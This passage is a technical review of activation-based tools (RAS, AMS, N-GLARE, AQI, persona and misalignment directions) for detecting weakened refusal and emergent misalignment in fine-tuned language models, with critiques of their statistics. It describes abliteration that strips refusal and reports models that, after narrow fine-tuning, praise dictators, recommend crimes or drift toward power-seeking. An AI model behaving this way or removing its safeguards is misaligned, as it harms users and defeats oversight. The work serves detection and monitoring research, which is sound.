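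Lee and colleagues also fitted probes on three base models that had no safety training. These probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on the same prompts, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of the ability to separate harmful from benign prompts therefore comes from pretraining. Because a probe can separate them even in a model that never learned to refuse, a high AUROC doesn't show that refusal is intact.

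### Projection against cosine

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked both projection and cosine during fine-tuning, using several refusal directions at once. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then for an activation $h$

$$\text{projection}=\|B^\top h\|,\qquad \text{cosine}=\frac{\|B^\top h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

The cosine compares $h$ with its own projection onto the refusal directions, so the two measures differ only by the length of $h$.

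Over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine on harmful prompts fell 31 percent, from 0.91 to 0.63, and the projection fell 32 percent. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7 to 41 percent. Both measures ranked the six checkpoints perfectly by ASR, but any quantity that changed steadily in one direction during a single run would do the same. The experiment also can't show which measure is better, because the two fell by almost the same proportion, which implies that the activations' length hardly changed.

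The starting cosine of 0.91 is surprisingly high because it means that a few refusal directions account for about 83 percent of the activation's squared length. This could happen in a model with strong anisotropy if the directions include a large component shared by all prompts. The cosine would then partly measure something other than refusal.

A second comparison is more informative because it covers separate training runs. Asif and Amiri added a penalty on movement along the refusal directions and tried six strengths, including zero. As the penalty increased, the final projression rose from 0.68 to 0.96 and ASR fell from 41 to 7 percent, while task performance fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. The cosine again rose with the projection, from 0.63 to 0.89.

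Asif and Amiri's behavioral results conflict with Cao and colleagues' on one point. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates of 33 to 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on math or medical questions, while Cao and colleagues found harmful compliance of 0.3 to 1.4 percent for the same model and datasets. Differences in training length, test requests or judging could explain the gap. A measure calibrated on one study's labels might appear inaccurate when tested against the other's.

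### When refusals increase

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too often. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of safety data from 0 to 100 percent. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 63 to 97 percent.

Their measure, FlowLens, pools activations from all prompts and layers and finds the main directions of variation. The team compares each model's third direction with that of the model trained without safety data, using the cosine between them. This cosine fell from 1.0 to 0.75 as the share of safety data grew. Across the 11 models, its Spearman correlation with false refusals is −0.94, but both also vary with the amount of safety data, which could explain the correlation. The best hint of a closer link is that the cosine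 rose from 0.82 to 0.84 between 50 and 60 percent safety data, while false refusals fell from 86 to 82 percent. At the next step both fell, which does not fit the negative correlation.

This method compares whole models, so it can't identify which prompts a model will wrongly refuse. Pooling the layers also gives later layers more influence, because activations in this model grow about a hundredfold with depth.

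Liu and colleagues designed FlowLens partly because cosines between activations can change with punctuation. They ran 450 XSTest prompts with and without a final question mark, using no chat template, and measured cosines at the last token. Through the layers, the cosine fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the question mark and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. The starting values differ because the activation before the first layer is just the vector for the last token, which is identical for every prompt that ends in a question mark and usually different for prompts that end in different words. Projections onto FlowLens's first direction were much more stable, with a correlation above 0.98 between the two versions. A chat template would also give every prompt the same last token, but it would move the measurement from the end of the request to the place where refusal is easiest to detect.

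## Scoring model variants by refusal alignment and cluster separation

Cao and colleagues ranked fine-tunes they had trained themselves, but most variants of open models come from strangers, who often remove refusal on purpose. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a count of 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety training on one public platform. Some are fine-tunes, and others are "abliterated", meaning someone edited the weights to stop the layers from writing along the refusal direction.

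Two tools from 2026 score model variants without using their answers. RAS (Refusal Alignment Score) compares a variant's activations on harmful requests with the aligned model's refusal directions. AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner) measures the gap between a variant's activations on harmful and harmless requests along a direction computed from the variant itself.

### How RAS turns a cosine into a score

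Huang and colleagues applied RAS to three model families: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. The official chat model of each family is its reference. The procedure has five stages:

1. Run 11 harmless and 11 harmful requests through the reference. At each layer, take the difference of means at the last token before the answer.
2. Choose a range of layers by hand, favoring those with a large, stable gap between the two kinds of request. The ranges were layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen.
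3. Score the reference and five to seven calibration models with known ASRs. The raw score $s$ is the average cosine between a model's activations and the reference's directions. Direct harmful requests and jailbreak versions of them count equally.
4. Use the calibration models to convert raw scores to a scale from 0 to 100.
5. Score new variants with all these settings fixed.

The fourth stage is needed because raw cosines have different ranges in different families. It starts from the drop $d=s_{\text{ref}}-s$ and divides it by $b$, the median drop among calibration models with an ASR of at least 80 percent. A multiplier $\gamma$ makes the penalty larger in families where the same relative drop comes with a larger rise in ASR. The result is

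$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{100}{1+\exp\!\big[5\,(\gamma d/b-0.75)\big]}.$$

The value of $b$ is 0.378 for Llama and 0.141 for Gemma. A raw drop of 0.14 is therefore typical of a Gemma model that has lost nearly all refusal, but it is little more than a third of the typical drop for a Llama model that has done the same. Every reference model scores 97.7 regardless of its ASR, so the scale measures change from the reference, not safety itself.

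The table gives the raw scores of the Llama reference and its calibration models, averaged over direct and jailbreak requests.

| Llama-3.1-8B model | Raw score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Official Instruct model (reference) | 0.238 | 10.6% |
| Configurable | 0.106 | 12.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.061 | 28.1% |
| Fireplace2 | 0.049 | 35.8% |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.004 | 93.9% |
| Uncensored (Rupesh2) | −0.103 | 63.3% |
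| DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored | −0.140 | 93.6% |
| Abliterated (mlabonne) | −0.168 | 93.3% |

The scores and ASRs broadly agree, but Lexi-Uncensored-V2 is a large exception. Its drop of about 0.235 gives a RAS of 68, while $100\times(1-\text{ASR})$ is only 6. On direct harmful requests alone, its cosine of 0.064 is close to Nemotron-Nano's 0.074, but Lexi's ASR is more than three times as high.

For Gemma, RAS is misleading in the opposite direction. A version trained on reasoning examples has an ASR of 7.6 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the reference, but its raw score is lower. The formula gives it a RAS of about 86, so it appears less safe than the reference when it is safer. This can happen if training changes how a model represents refusal without making it refuse less, because RAS measures similarity to one model's way of refusing.

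### What the 18 held-out variants show

The Spearman correlation of 0.851 reported earlier comes from six new variants in each family. The Pearson correlation was 0.934. RAS ordered 83 percent of all pairs correctly, with 89 percent correct for pairs within a family and 81 percent for pairs from different families.

Much of this agreement could come from separating deliberately uncensored models from the rest. Judging by their names, eight of the 18 variants are uncensored or abliterated, including two made with Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration. If these eight have the highest ASRs, a score that places them below the other ten but orders the models within each group at random would, on average, have a Spearman correlation of 0.74 and order 76 percent of pairs correctly.

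In Gemma, three of the six variants belong to the uncensored group. A score that separated this group from the other three variants but ordered the variants within each group at random would average a Spearman correlation of 0.771 and order 80 percent of pairs correctly, which is exactly what Huang and colleagues report for RAS. The Gemma result is therefore no evidence that RAS can rank the milder variants. RAS reached a higher Spearman correlation in Llama and Qwen, 0.943 in each, but with only six models the 95 percent interval runs from 0.52 to 1.

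The relationship between raw score and ASR depends on how a model was modified. In a controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues removed refusal directions from the Llama reference in 12 small steps. The raw score fell and the ASR rose at every step, with the ASR increasing from 10.6 to 90.3 percent over the whole experiment. After the fourth step, the raw score was 0.002 and the ASR was 45 percent. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a fine-tuned model, has almost the same raw score but twice the ASR. A calibration based on abliterated models may therefore understate the risk from fine-tuned ones.

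The small number of prompts adds some uncertainty. Huang and colleagues drew random sets of 11 from a pool of 200 and scored the Llama reference on each. If the errors on direct and jailbreak requests are independent, the raw score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Using the same prompts for every variant cancels part of this error, but some score differences of interest are even smaller. For example, one Gemma fine-tune has an ASR 11 points higher than the reference's, but their scores differ by only 0.012. Directions computed from five different prompt sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.939, though this test also covered only the Llama reference.

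Huang and colleagues chose the layer ranges by hand, looking at how well each one separated the calibration models, and fixed them before the final scoring. Another analyst could reasonably choose different ranges, and the study did not test whether that would change the ranking of variants. The target and calibration sets may also overlap, because one Qwen target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v3, has the same name as a calibration model, although the paper describes the two sets as separate.

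### AMS and its four kinds of modification

AMS needs no calibration models. It uses 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. At layers between 40 and 80 percent of the model's depth, it computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the final token and measures the separation $d'$ along that direction. It keeps the layer with the largest separation. A value above 3.5 is a pass, and a value below 2 is critical. An optional second test compares the direction with that of a trusted copy of the model.

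Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) states that removing safety training makes this separation collapse. Messenger's later results, from 14 models in four families, support a weaker claim. Separation had a Pearson correlation of −0.546 with harmful compliance (p = 0.043), but the Spearman correlation of −0.423 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Among the eight models with a separation above 3.5, compliance ranged from 5 to 100 percent.

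Messenger explains the exceptions by dividing the modified models into four classes. The table gives one example of each. For comparison, the official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a separation of 5.67 and gemma-2-9b-it has 4.66.

| Modification | Example | Separation | Cosine with original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Dolphin-2.9 (Llama-3-8B) | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
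| Abliteration that shrinks the gap and turns the direction | Llama-3.1-8B abliterated | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Abliteration that mainly turns the direction | Gemma-2-9B abliterated | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that preserves both | DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored | 5.45 | "Preserved" | 97% |

Models without safety training fit the original idea best. Two base models, which had no instruction training, had separations of 0.48 and 0.69. A low separation along the difference of means shows only that this direction is a poor classifier. Messenger's conclusion that such models never learned to represent harmful and harmless content in distinct regions goes too far, because Lee and colleagues' probes separated the two kinds of prompt in base models with an AUROC above 0.9.

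The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different methods. The standard edit worked on Llama. The maker of the Gemma version reported that this edit worked less well on Gemma, because Gemma normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so they used a modified procedure. The resulting model complied with every test request but had almost the same cluster separation as the original at every layer.

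Messenger relies on the second test to catch the Gemma model, but the evidence is weak. A model fails this test if the cosine with the original direction is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20 percent. At the layer AMS would normally choose, the cosine was 0.83 and the change about 15 percent, so the model would pass there. It fails only at other layers, where the cosine falls as low as 0.70. Messenger also did not report how much the direction moves in a harmless fine-tune, and the only model that passed was the official Llama compared with itself.

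DarkIdol is the most important case because its maker fine-tuned it to answer harmful requests, yet its AMS score is nearly the same as the official model's. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer from 20 to 90 percent of the model's depth, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. Messenger also classifies DarkIdol's direction as preserved but gives no cosine for it. The paper suggests that the training may have changed only how the last layers turn activations into words, and concludes that no method based on middle-layer activations can detect this class of model.

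### Noise in separation and in compliance

The separation has a large sampling error because AMS computes the direction and tests it on the same 32 prompts. Suppose that activations vary equally in $D$ independent directions, and that two groups of $n$ prompts are random draws from the same distribution. Their means still differ by chance, and along the line between them the separation is about

$$d'\approx\sqrt{2D/n}.$$

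With 16 prompts per group and $D=50$, this is 2.5, above the threshold for "critical", even though the groups do not differ. The base models' readings suggest that the effect is smaller in practice, at least in those models. Testing the direction on new prompts would remove the effect.

Messenger estimated the error by resampling the 16 pairs. The 95 percent intervals had a median width of 3.4, and the reading for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 8.37, lay above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval. Under that rule, only two of the 14 models would pass, and gemma-2-9b-it, which complied with 5 percent of harmful requests, would fail.

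The compliance figures are also rough because each model was tested on only 20 requests, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points when the true rate is near 50 percent. The judge searches the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases. Messenger measured 57 percent compliance for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Huang and colleagues measured 10.6 percent with different requests and a language model as judge. But substituting the lower figure would only change AMS's correlation from about −0.55 to −0.59, so this disagreement explains little of why the correlation is weak.

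### Why RAS detects DarkIdol and AMS does not

Four models appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Raw RAS score | ASR (Huang) | AMS separation | Compliance (Messenger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.238 | 10.6% | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B abliterated | −0.168 | 93.3% | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored | −0.140 | 93.6% | 5.45 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.242 | 23.6% | 4.94 | 38% |

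DarkIdol's raw RAS is almost as low as the abliterated model's, so Messenger's conclusion that activation-based methods cannot detect this kind of fine-tuning is too strong. Although DarkIdol was a calibration model, this result doesn't depend on the calibration, because the raw score doesn't use ASR.

Calibration doesn't explain the rest of the gap between the two tools either, because within a family the RAS formula preserves the order of the raw scores and so cannot improve the ranking. AMS does poorly even within one family. Among its five models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the Pearson correlation between separation and compliance is about −0.06, though that is a very small sample.

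The choice of models matters more. Many of the variants Huang and colleagues scored had their refusal direction removed, which is the change RAS is best suited to detect. Messenger's 14 models include two on which AMS fails badly, DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma. Without them, the Pearson correlation would be about −0.74. With so few models, the correlation depends as much on which ones the researcher picked as on the measure.

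The reference direction clearly helps RAS when a modification turns the refusal direction, as in the abliterated models. But if Messenger is right that the direction barely changed in DarkIdol, both tools would be using nearly the same direction, so the reference direction can't fully explain the DarkIdol result. Two other differences between the tools could account for it.

One is that RAS measures where harmful requests lie along the refusal direction, while AMS measures only how far they are from harmless ones. AMS would therefore miss the case described earlier, in which fine-tuning moves both groups down the refusal direction together. RAS would detect it because the harmful requests' cosine with that direction falls (from 0.06 to 0 in the three-number model). Such a shift would produce the readings reported for DarkIdol.

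The other possible explanation is that the two measures used activations from different tokens. Huang and colleagues put every prompt in the chat template and measured just before the answer. Messenger mentions the template only for generating answers, and the example code passes the model a prompt without it. If the scan did the same, AMS measured activations at the last token of the request. At that token, Cao and colleagues' probe separated harmful from harmless requests just as well after refusal had weakened. Running both measures on DarkIdol at both tokens would show which explanation is right.

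Messenger suggests measuring the model's output probabilities to catch cases like DarkIdol. *GradShield* (2026) did this during fine-tuning on a dataset that mixed harmful examples with ordinary dialogue summaries. The most likely first word of the answer changed from "I" to "Sure" within 10 to 25 steps, depending on the model, and a score based on these first-word values tracked the ASR. This takes no more compute than an activation measure and needs no reference direction. But like other measurements taken before the answer, it can predict the opening words correctly and still mispredict whether the model eventually helps.

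### Angles along a conversation

In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models from different families by tracking their activations across prepared conversations. These included benign conversations, multi-turn jailbreaks, repeated plain harmful requests, and copies of the jailbreaks with every assistant reply replaced by a refusal. The model under test only reads these texts, so the method needs no generated answers.

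Just before each assistant turn $t$, the method records the last token's activation $h_t$, averaged over a group of layers. It fits a low-dimensional subspace to the activations from benign conversations and calls the part of $h_t$ outside it the residual $r_t$. The angle at that turn is then

$$\theta_t=\arccos\frac{(h_{t+1}-h_t)\cdot r_t}{\|h_{t+1}-h_t\|\,\|r_t\|}.$$

An angle below 90 degrees means the conversation is moving further from benign activations. Lin and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of angles in two kinds of conversation at successive stages. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

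The final score is the average of two ratios. The first is the total divergence between jailbreak and benign conversations divided by the total divergence between plain harmful and benign conversations. It is high if the model's activations separate jailbreaks from benign conversations almost as clearly as they separate plain harmful requests from benign ones. The second ratio is the lowest divergence between jailbreaks and their refusal versions divided by the highest. It falls if this divergence disappears at some stage.

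Lin and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of models with one from 21 red-teaming tests containing more than 7,000 cases. They report strong agreement, nearly perfect within selected subsets and somewhat lower as they added models, but give no coefficient in the text. In their appendix table, however, the average of the two ratios has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.1 with the overall safety score across the 35 models with complete entries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has the lowest average and the third-highest safety score. If the published ranking is based on that safety score, the claim of strong agreement does not hold for the full set.

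The ranking also depends on the conversations used. Across four jailbreak datasets, the rankings had a mean pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.715. They are reasonably stable, but their differences limit how well the scores from every dataset could match one fixed ranking by behavior.

The evidence better supports using N-GLARE to follow one model through training. Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. In 74 percent of runs, the divergence between jailbreaks and their refusal versions changed before the refusal rate, which the team measured by counting keywords, by a median of 4.4 steps. The divergence changed before the rate of unsafe answers in 45 percent of runs and after it in 48 percent. It therefore gave some early warning of changes in refusal phrases, but not of changes in harmful answers.

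### Clustering indices

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which treats safe and unsafe texts as two clusters and measures how compact and well separated they are. It combines two standard clustering indices, Xie–Beni (XBI) and Calinski–Harabasz (CHI), with equal weight by default:

$$\mathrm{AQI}=\lambda\,\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CHI}.$$

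Borah and colleagues present XBI as a measure of local compactness and CHI as a measure of global separation. But with two clusters of equal size, they contain the same information. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two centers, $W$ the sum of squared distances from each point to its own center, and $n$ the number of points. Then

$$\frac1{\mathrm{XBI}}=\frac{n\Delta^2}{W},\qquad \mathrm{CHI}=\frac{n-2}{4}\cdot\frac{n\Delta^2}{W}.$$

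The two terms that $\lambda$ weights are constant multiples of each other, so changing $\lambda$ only rescales AQI. The index is essentially the squared separation between the clusters divided by their spread in all directions, rather than along one. Like AMS, it uses no reference model and would not change if both clusters shifted together.

AQI takes a weighted average over layers, with weights trained to push safe and unsafe texts apart. The safe prompts are exam-style questions and the unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and hate speech, so the clusters differ in style and topic as well as safety. A model could separate the two sets well without any tendency to refuse.

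Borah and colleagues compared AQI with behavior in four conditions based on Llama-2-Chat 7B. AQI was 0.85, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and a GPT-4-based rating of the answers was 0.82, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. Both measures rank the conditions in the same order, but the first and last conditions use the same model with different prompts, so the comparison covers only three models. Borah and colleagues also report Pearson correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 between AQI and the ratings of the answers. Those ratings cover helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, and they did not compare AQI with ASR. They caution that an AQI of 0.70 may mean different things in different models, and they offer no calibration like the one in RAS.

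Borah and colleagues trusted AQI when it disagreed with the ratings. Further training on ordinary chat data lowered AQI from 0.85 to 0.68, while the rating barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. They interpret the drop in AQI as hidden damage to safety, but it could equally be a change in activations that has no effect on behavior. Only a later attack or further training could show which explanation is right.

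In another test, Borah and colleagues made one model choose its words more randomly. The rating of its answers fell from 0.82 to 0.42, but AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. They count this stability as an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how often a deployed model will give harmful answers, because AQI barely changed when the model's behavior changed a lot.

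## Persona and misalignment directions as measures of character change

A model can keep refusing requests for bomb instructions and still change for the worse in other ways, such as flattering users, inventing facts or giving reckless advice. Researchers study these broader changes with the same tools they use for refusal, a difference of means and a projection, but the directions they compute represent character traits.

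Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful dataset makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

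In these studies, a judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20 percent on eight selected questions but 6 percent on a set of 48.

### From a trait to a number

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measure a trait such as evil or sycophancy with a direction they call a persona vector. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations of the two sets of answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the recipe to 53 traits, averages the residual-stream activation at layer $l$ over the tokens of each answer before taking this difference, $v_l$. To measure the effect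 of fine-tuning, researchers run the same questions through the original and the fine-tuned model and project the shift in the average activation $\bar h$ onto the vector:

$$\text{shift along the trait}=\frac{v_l\cdot(\bar h_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar h_{\text{original}})}{\|v_l\|}.$$

They compare this number with how strongly the trait appears in the answers, as rated by a judge model from 0 to 100. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, give the formula for this trait expression score. It uses the probability $p_s$ that the judge assigns to each whole-number score $s$:

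$$\text{trait expression}=\frac{\sum_s s\,p_s}{\sum_s p_s}.$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 80 and 0.2 to a score of 90, and the rest goes to words that aren't scores, the result is 82.5.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) credits Chen, Arditi and colleagues with showing that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. However, Nadaf reports that they acknowledge their monitoring correlations come mostly from distinguishing types of prompt, and shrink once prompt type is controlled for. If two groups of prompts differ by three standard deviations in both projection and trait expression, the overall correlation is 0.69 even when the two quantities are unrelated within each group. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also found that negative traits move together, so a rise along the evil vector is weak evidence of an increase in evil specifically.

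Su and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. They built an evil vector for Qwen2.5-14B and trained a version of the model to give malicious answers only when a trigger such as "persona: evil" came before the question. Projection and trait expression were both low without the trigger and high with it. The difference between the two conditions could produce that pattern by itself, and the paper reports no correlation within either condition. The paper also compares successful persona-style jailbreaks with plain requests that failed, so the type of prompt differs along with the outcome.

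In the same paper, training on evil answers moved activations further along the evil vector than training on incorrect advice, and it produced more evil behavior. The paper presents this projection as a way to anticipate a dataset's effect, but calculating it requires a model already trained on that dataset, because it compares activations from the fine-tuned and original models. A forecast made before training would use only the original model and the training data.

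Averaging over the answer also means that malicious text may raise the measurement regardless of the model's state before it began to write. Nadaf avoids this when constructing directions by giving the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful, so the difference reflects only the supposed speaker. These directions still overlapped considerably with the model's general "assistant" direction (average cosine 0.565), so a shift along them could partly reflect a loss of the usual assistant manner.

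### A persona vector against plain distance

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared an evil vector with other measures. They rebuilt the vector from the published prompts, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and took measurements every ten training steps. For each measure and model, they fitted a formula on four datasets to predict the misalignment rate, then tested it on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

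Their own method uses seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. It averages the activation at the template's last token over 115 neutral prompts and projects that average onto each direction, so the result doesn't depend on what the model writes.

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
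|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona vector, linear formula | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| L2 distance, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The evil vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged many safe ones, and plain L2 distance ranked the checkpoints slightly better. The seven traits had a clear advantage only with methods, such as a random forest, that can fit curved relationships and combinations of traits.

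L2 distance probably did well because the test contained few safe checkpoints whose activations had shifted far. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from training on a dataset of number sequences that barely shifted the activations and never made a model dangerous. The other 95 came from runs that crossed the 6 percent threshold at some point. On such data, a measure of how much training changed the model can appear to track misalignment.

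Nghiem and colleagues removed this shortcut with a matched experiment. They trained each model on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. Only the reckless answers made the models dangerous, but within the seven-trait space, the harmless answers moved activations 72 percent as far as the reckless ones in Llama and 65 percent as far in Qwen. The seven-trait monitor still worked, missing 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9 percent of safe ones.

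The calibration did not always carry over to other models. A random forest fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on data from that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4 percent. A monitor calibrated on clean models also never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when the new training began.

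### One direction for every misaligned model?

A single misalignment direction would make such calibration much easier. Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They subtracted the original model's average activation from each misaligned model's and found that the resulting directions were nearly the same across training datasets. According to Nadaf, the cosines between them were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from other misaligned models eliminated 90 and 78 percent of their misalignment.

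Nadaf found similar agreement among three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports advice. Their shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. But all three datasets consist of advice, and all three models started from the same checkpoint.

High cosines could partly reflect this common format. Suppose each shift is the sum of a part $a$ that any advice training would produce and a part $u_i$ specific to the dataset. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to $a$ and to each other, then

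$$\cos(a+u_1,\;a+u_2)=\frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|u\|^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.8 when the common part is twice as long as each specific part, even if the common part has nothing to do with misalignment. This is a real concern because, within Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait space, training on math problems moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did. Soligo and colleagues' removal experiment suggests that the common part includes something relevant to misalignment, but it doesn't show how much.

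*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim on data in other formats. Besides insecure code, it uses "aesthetic" data, in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It also uses versions of the medical and aesthetic datasets rewritten as programming exercises with the same content. For instance, a question about favorite music becomes a request for a function that returns the answer. The table gives the cosine between misalignment directions, averaged across layers.

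| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

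In the Qwen model, the similarity between directions depended more on the datasets' format than on their subject. The directions for medical advice and musical taste had a cosine of 0.80 when both datasets used ordinary conversation. Rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction that had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

The low cosines alone do not prove that each dataset causes a different kind of misalignment. Training in code format also produced less misalignment, so the directions from that training may mostly reflect changes related to code. Two directions can have similar effects even when their cosine is low. Nadaf cites a study of pretraining in which a persona vector from an early checkpoint had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final vector but could still steer the finished model.

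Li and colleagues therefore also tested the directions by removing them. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. This result comes from one model and one layer, and removing a random direction in the same way would show how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction. Still, a defense that assumed one shared direction and removed the insecure-code one would have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers.

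One fixed direction is unsuitable as a general measure of misalignment. If an auditor used the Olmo financial-advice direction, a model that moved one unit along the medical direction would score 0.77, while one that moved one unit along the insecure-code direction would score 0.18 and would have to move more than four times as far to get the same score. On the medical direction, the insecure-code model would score slightly below zero. A low score therefore can't rule out misalignment from another source, though a high score can still be useful when the training data resembles the data used to find the direction. Li and colleagues also found that, even for a single misaligned model, the projection did not reliably predict how small changes to a prompt would affect its answers.

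### When reasoning hides the change

Even a trait reading that closely tracks the training data can fail to match a model's answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared Nghiem and colleagues' trait readings with behavior in Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each fine-tune used 6,000 medical questions, and the share of harmful answers ranged from none to all. The reference was the version trained only on correct answers.

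The main behavioral test has 30 questions, each in six phrasings, about whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Kaplan first measured the test's noise by sampling every model twice. The two samples differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and with reasoning enabled, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points.

The table shows the results for Qwen. The internal reading is the shift along the power-seeking direction, as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version.

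| Harmful share of answers | Internal reading | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

Aligned answers fell as the internal reading rose when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on, the same weights showed no detectable change in behavior until the harmful share reached 90 percent. A rank correlation would hide this difference. Across these six versions, the Spearman correlation between the internal reading and the fall in aligned answers is 1 with reasoning off and about 0.99 with reasoning on, even though the reasoning-on falls were within the noise up to a 75 percent harmful share.

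Kaplan reports that the two measures also agreed in Llama, but less closely. At a 75 percent harmful share, the power-seeking reading had reached 94 percent of its full shift, while the fall in aligned answers was only 61 percent complete.

In a separate run of Qwen at a 75 percent harmful share, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the fall in aligned answers from 21 points to 5. Meaningless text of the same length seemed to hide some of it too, though less reliably. The reasoning did not appear to conceal bad intentions, since fewer than 2 percent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

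The shift along the power-seeking direction was measured on the prompt, with reasoning switched off, so it is not surprising that it matched the answers given without reasoning. Measuring it again after the reasoning, just before the final answer, would show whether the shift disappears or remains while the model answers well.

The readings also responded to harmless training. Training Qwen on correct medical advice made it no less aligned on the behavioral test, yet shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as switching from correct to harmful advice did. If both shifts have the same sign, someone comparing the model trained only on harmful advice with the original would attribute the whole shift to the harmful advice, when about two thirds of it came from training on medical advice of any kind.

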